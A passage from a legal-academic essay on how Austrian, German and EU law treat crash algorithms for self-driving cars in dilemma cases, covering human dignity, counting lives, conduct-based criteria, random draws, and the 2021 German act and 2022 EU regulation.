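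Another reply is that a rule can be in someone's interest without giving the state permission to kill him. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", in which doctors would kill a healthy person, chosen at random, whenever his organs could save several patients. Such a lottery could lower everyone's risk of dying, yet hardly anyone would accept it. One can answer that a crash algorithm is different because the doctors need the victim's body, whereas the car's manoeuvre would work just as well if the cyclist were not there. But then lower risk is not enough by itself to justify the algorithm, and the argument also depends on a narrower idea of using people as means than the one in the German judgment.

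A car that stays in its lane is also following its software, though. If parliament refuses to count lives, it still chooses a rule under which particular people die, and in the example more people die under that rule. This is the best argument for counting lives. It weakens the claim that only the swerving car kills, but it does not show that the cyclist must give up his life because two other people are in danger.

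### Conduct as a reason

The 2006 judgment contains an argument for considering people's conduct. The Federal Constitutional Court found that shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity. It reasoned that holding people responsible for what they have freely done treats them as persons and not as objects. The attackers could also save themselves at any time by giving up their plan.

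Pedestrians who cross on red are very different from these attackers. They do not want to hurt anyone, and by the time the dilemma arises they can no longer get out of the way. In Austria they would normally face a fine, and the constitution has abolished the death penalty even for murder. A minor traffic offence therefore does not seem to justify letting one person die, let alone letting two people die instead of one.

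A supporter of the rule could answer that it is not a punishment. The pedestrians created the danger, somebody will die of it, and the cyclist relied on a traffic light that was meant to protect him. Von Ungern-Sternberg considers such a criterion legitimate because it depends on responsibility and encourages people to obey the rules. (Minimising harm can have the opposite effect, because it gives the car a reason to hit a cyclist with a helmet, who is more likely to survive, instead of one without.) But the supporter's answer works only if the offence helped cause the dilemma. If the cyclist's rear reflector is missing, he has broken a rule, but that isn't why two pedestrians are in front of the car.

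Von Ungern-Sternberg doubts whether a car can reliably recognise an offence and attribute it to the right person. A camera may register that someone is on the crossing during a red light, but not that he started on green and walks slowly because of a bad hip. The person may also be a child, and under Austrian traffic law drivers already may not rely on children to obey the rules. The constitution also forbids discrimination against disabled people. A conduct-based criterion that ignored such explanations would soon become, in effect, a person-oriented rule.

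She also suggests a simpler rule, which would keep a self-driving car in its lane, or at least on the road, in every dilemma. The lane would work like a railway track, so people outside it would know they were safe from the car. In the example, the two pedestrians would die, as they would under the conduct-based criterion, but the car would not have to establish whether anyone was at fault. The disadvantage is that the car would also kill two pedestrians who were crossing on green.

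### Leaving it to chance

A random draw avoids these difficulties because it requires no information about the people involved. Von Ungern-Sternberg regards it as an impartial way to distribute risk and mentions the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War. That lottery was probably not quite fair, because the organisers seem to have mixed the balls badly. For a self-driving car, simulating the draw many times could show whether both sides die about equally often.

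A coin toss leads to more deaths on average than minimising deaths does, and the gap grows with the difference in numbers. With two people on one side and one on the other, the average is 1.5 deaths instead of one. With ten against one, it is 5.5 instead of one. Some philosophers prefer a weighted draw, which would give each of the three people in the example an equal chance of deciding the outcome. The cyclist would then die with a probability of 2/3 and the pedestrians with a probability of 1/3, for an average of 1.33 deaths. This saves more lives than a coin toss, but it relies on counting people, so it is doubtful whether Eisenberger's ban would allow it.

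Choosing the victim at random is also hard to reconcile with the German judgment. If the cyclist is selected, the car swerves and kills an innocent person to save others, just as it would if it were programmed to save the greater number. Random choice satisfies the demand for equality because it ranks nobody's life below anyone else's, but the cyclist is as helpless as the passengers in the airliner. It is easiest to defend when there is one person on each side and neither has done anything wrong, since it then causes no additional deaths and there is no better basis for choosing between them.

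## How the work was received and what others decided

The trolley chapter seems to have drawn little response. One author in Vienna lists it in a footnote, and another in Munich discusses its argument. It does not seem to have led to any press interviews.

The 2017 book as a whole got a better reception. The Austrian bar journal's 2018 review recommends it to beginners and to readers who want to go deeper, and praises its clear layout, diagrams and the summaries in the editors' introduction. It describes the effects on lawyers' own work as especially exciting, since accident cases may dwindle while disputes about liability and data protection grow. It mentions the trolley chapter only in a list of the six chapters on Austrian law and doesn't comment on its conclusions.

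### Citations of the book and of the chapter

Feldmann's 2019 outline lists the book but does not cite the trolley chapter. He uses Bruckmüller and Schumann's chapter on criminal law, and relies on Rohregger and Kay for dilemma situations. His 2023 book has a long chapter on dilemma situations which, according to the index, covers human dignity, the equality principle, the weighing of lives by quality and by number, and chance. Eisenberger's chapter covers much the same topics, but anyone who tests crash algorithms against fundamental rights is likely to arrive at them, so the overlap does not show that he took them from her.

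Weichbold (2019) cites the trolley chapter in a footnote to the outline of his doctoral thesis, *Autonomes Fahren und Versicherungsrecht*. He gives it as an example of work on moral dilemmas from the standpoint of legal philosophy and fundamental rights, then turns to his own subject, insurance law.

Lando Kirchmair, who works at the university of the German armed forces in Munich, gives the fullest response. As far as he can see, Eisenberger was the first in the Austrian legal literature to take a position on crash algorithms. He agrees with her that the right to life supports allowing cars that make the roads safer, and that private companies may not decide who lives and who dies. He rejects her claims that a crash algorithm may not include the option of killing the fewest people, and that offsetting lives violates human dignity in Austria too.

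Kirchmair also writes that Eisenberger's position meets with opposition in Austria. But the two authors he names, Christoph Bezemek and Harald Eberhard, wrote about hijacked aircraft in 2007 and 2009, so neither was replying to her. Eberhard treated shooting down an airliner as emergency aid, which the state may use if it is proportionate. In support of her position, Kirchmair cites a 2011 article on weighing human lives by Kristoffel Grechenig and Konrad Lachmayer, who later co-edited the 2017 book. So Austrian lawyers were already arguing about the principle before Eisenberger applied it to cars.

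Later authors, even in Vienna, may have found German official documents a more obvious starting point. Rogetzer's master's thesis, *Ethische Aspekte beim Einsatz autonomer Fahrzeuge* (2024), works through 19 crash scenarios and has separate sections on the German Ethics Commission and the German act of 2021.

### The German Ethics Commission

The German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. It presented 20 theses in June 2017, according to the German politics journal APuZ (2018). The editors finished the 2017 book that summer, so the commission and the Austrian authors were working at about the same time. There is no evidence that either influenced the other.

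The table compares Eisenberger's results with the commission's rules and with the German and EU legislation that followed.

| | Personal features | Number of victims | Traffic offences or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberger, 2017 | Regularly fail the equality principle | May not decide | Possibly allowed in certain conflicts |
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | Strictly forbidden | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No express rule |
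| German act, 2021 | Forbidden when lives are at stake on both sides | No express rule | No express rule |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Forbidden when lives are at stake on both sides | No express rule | No express rule |

The commission's Rule 9 forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which Eisenberger also rules out. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

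It is hard to see how a car could reduce the number of victims in a dilemma without offsetting them against one another, and Kirchmair finds the commission's explanation confused. The commission first adopts the reasoning of the 2006 judgment on hijacked airliners, then notes that programmers do not know who the victims will be. If the software lowers every road user's risk equally, the commission argues, programming it that way was in the interest even of the people it later kills. Yet the commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Finally, it suggests that the answer might differ if several people are already in immediate danger. The members admitted they had not reached a consensus and recommended further study.

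A case that the German jurist Josef Kohler devised in 1915 may help to reconcile these statements. A car cannot stop in time, and there are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, so the driver can only choose whom to hit. If all of them count as already in danger, the commission might let the car hit the smallest group, but it would still protect a pedestrian on the pavement, whom the car could hit only by leaving the road. On this reading, the commission differs from Eisenberger only when everyone who might die is already in danger. But the people to the left and right in Kohler's case are in danger only because the driver might steer towards them, and the same is true of the pedestrian.

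In Rule 8, the commission says that decisions in genuine dilemmas depend on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise them clearly or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. But Eisenberger argues that a legal framework must be in place before the cars go on sale. The two views are compatible if the framework only excludes certain crash rules. If a parliament took Rule 8 as a reason to enact nothing, however, manufacturers would still have to write the software without that framework.

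### The German act and the EU regulation

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021. Section 1e requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of the interests at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh the options further based on personal characteristics.

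Parliament adopted much of what the commission had proposed but left out the general ban on offsetting victims. It also did not require cars to save the larger number. A manufacturer could argue that killing one person instead of two reduces harm. An opponent could answer that courts must interpret the statute in the light of human dignity, and therefore of the 2006 judgment. Eisenberger would answer that the constitution excludes the manufacturer's reading. The wording of the act does not clearly support either side. It also does not clearly exclude the criteria she considers possible, since crossing on red is hardly a personal characteristic and a random draw ignores such characteristics.

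A decree of June 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", under which a car may not rank the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. In 2016 a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. The rule does not require cars to rank the lives of people outside higher either, so the programmer still needs another criterion for choosing between one passenger and one pedestrian, such as chance, which Eisenberger might accept.

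The EU followed in August 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It contains the same two bans, on weighting people by personal characteristics and on ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. It also requires the system to brake or swerve to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and to minimise risks to the safety of occupants and other road users. Kirchmair notes that one could read this as an instruction to steer towards the smaller group, but the regulation does not say so and leaves open the question on which Eisenberger is firmest.

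It also creates a new uncertainty, because the system should take account of how vulnerable road users are. That makes sense when the choice is between a cyclist and someone protected by a car. But an old pedestrian is also more vulnerable than a young one, and software that spared the old for this reason would come close to weighing people by personal characteristics, which the regulation forbids.

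These European rules are brief, but in 2023 Kirchmair found no federal or state rules on dilemma situations in the United States. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission declined to propose a concrete solution for every dilemma and wanted to involve the public instead.

### Kirchmair's case for a European rule

Kirchmair mainly criticizes the German act for leaving the choice between a larger and a smaller group to carmakers. He argues that general instructions such as "reduce harm" may be enough for human drivers, but that software needs more precise ones, if necessary with numbers. He also thinks that Germany's reasons for leaving the choice open do not apply in the rest of Europe, where human dignity has a weaker or less explicit basis. He would therefore judge a European rule by the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

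Kirchmair argues that every option needs a justification under Article 2. The state lets the larger group die if it forbids cars to count lives, but is responsible for the deaths in the smaller group if it orders them to count. A random draw kills more people on average than counting does, and if the state does nothing, private companies decide. He concludes that Article 2 probably neither forbids nor requires counting lives, but that the duty to protect may favour saving the larger group, even when people in the smaller group are almost certain to die.

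Article 2 permits lethal force only for purposes such as defending someone against unlawful violence, and Kirchmair admits that these exceptions do not fit a car in a dilemma situation. He relies instead on cases in which the Strasbourg court accepted deadly force as absolutely necessary. This step is weak, because absolute necessity is a condition for applying the listed exceptions, not another exception. His argument is stronger when he treats a crash rule as a way of regulating risk, especially since software usually compares chances of harm rather than certain deaths.

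To justify the distribution of that risk, Kirchmair describes all road users as a community exposed to a similar danger. Like von Ungern-Sternberg, he argues from what they would choose before an accident. The lone cyclist's objection applies here too, and Kirchmair himself cites the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf as denying that road users form such a community.

Kirchmair also gives some weight to public opinion. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that presented more than two million people with crash scenarios, most participants wanted the car to save the larger group. In a later study, people still preferred this when they could also choose to treat both groups equally. Kirchmair wants most people to be able to accept the rule, though he does not think a survey can settle the law. A defender of Eisenberger could reply that fundamental rights exist partly to protect people whom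 a majority would sacrifice. Moral Machine participants also showed preferences based on personal features, which the German and EU rules reject.

Kirchmair's argument about dignity overlooks Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which declares human dignity inviolable. The Charter binds the EU's institutions when they make rules for type approval, so Eisenberger's view has a clearer textual basis in EU law than in the Austrian constitution. However, the EU's Court of Justice would not have to interpret dignity as strictly as the German court does. The Convention may not produce a uniform rule either. Kirchmair accepts that the Strasbourg court might leave states some discretion, in which case Austria could forbid what another country requires.

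### The book by Paulo and Kirchmair

In 2025 Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo published *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Much of it is a dialogue between two invented professors. Principia argues from law and moral duties and distrusts surveys, while Skeptico thinks the public's preferences should count for something. In the review article *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) praises this approach but regrets the lack of an engineer, and so adds a third character called Technico.

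According to Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair think it is permissible to redirect a car to avoid greater harm, but not to use a person as a means of stopping it. In their example, the brakes of an empty self-driving car fail and it heads for five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to steer a very small car, with one passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair reject this because the passenger's car would serve as a barrier. Eisenberger would presumably reject it too, but her ban also covers an ordinary swerve towards the smaller group, which they allow.

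Hölzer objects that philosophers have found no convincing explanation for treating these cases differently. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended turning the trolley in 1985 but changed her mind in 2008. Hölzer also criticises the authors for assuming that cars can drive anywhere, when real systems work only in the conditions engineers designed them for. He warns that a fall in accidents overall could hide a shift of risk from people inside cars to people outside.

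He himself proposes that a car should brake in a crash scenario and not swerve. This resembles von Ungern-Sternberg's suggestion of keeping the car in its lane, and it would fit Eisenberger's ban because the car would not need to count or classify anyone. Braking also lowers the speed of the impact, so the people in front may survive. As an absolute rule, the proposal would conflict with the EU regulation, under which the car should swerve when that is appropriate, for example onto an empty verge. It is more attractive as a default for cases in which swerving would endanger someone else.

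### What applies in Austria

Austria does not seem to have enacted a crash rule of its own. A company can meet the testing requirements of the Automated Driving Regulation, as it stood in May 2026, without any particular rule for dilemma situations.

Austrian law has traditionally assumed that someone is driving. According to unternehmerweb's *Rechtsfragen bei autonomen Fahrzeugen*, an undated guide for businesses, the Motor Vehicles Act requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, with exceptions for tests. The guide says that drivers in Germany may turn their attention away from the traffic when using highly automated systems if they remain ready to take over.

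The EU regulation of 2022 applies directly in Austria. A manufacturer that seeks EU approval for a fully automated vehicle therefore may not program it to weigh people by personal characteristics or to put its occupants first. These bans give Austria part of the legal framework that Eisenberger demands, but they do not stop a manufacturer from programming the car to kill the smaller group.

The Austrian parliament could not easily impose a ban on counting lives for approved vehicles. EU law generally prevents a member state from refusing a type-approved vehicle because of features that the EU's technical rules already cover. Austria can still decide through its traffic law whether cars may drive on its roads without a driver, but a ban on counting lives would probably have to come from the EU.
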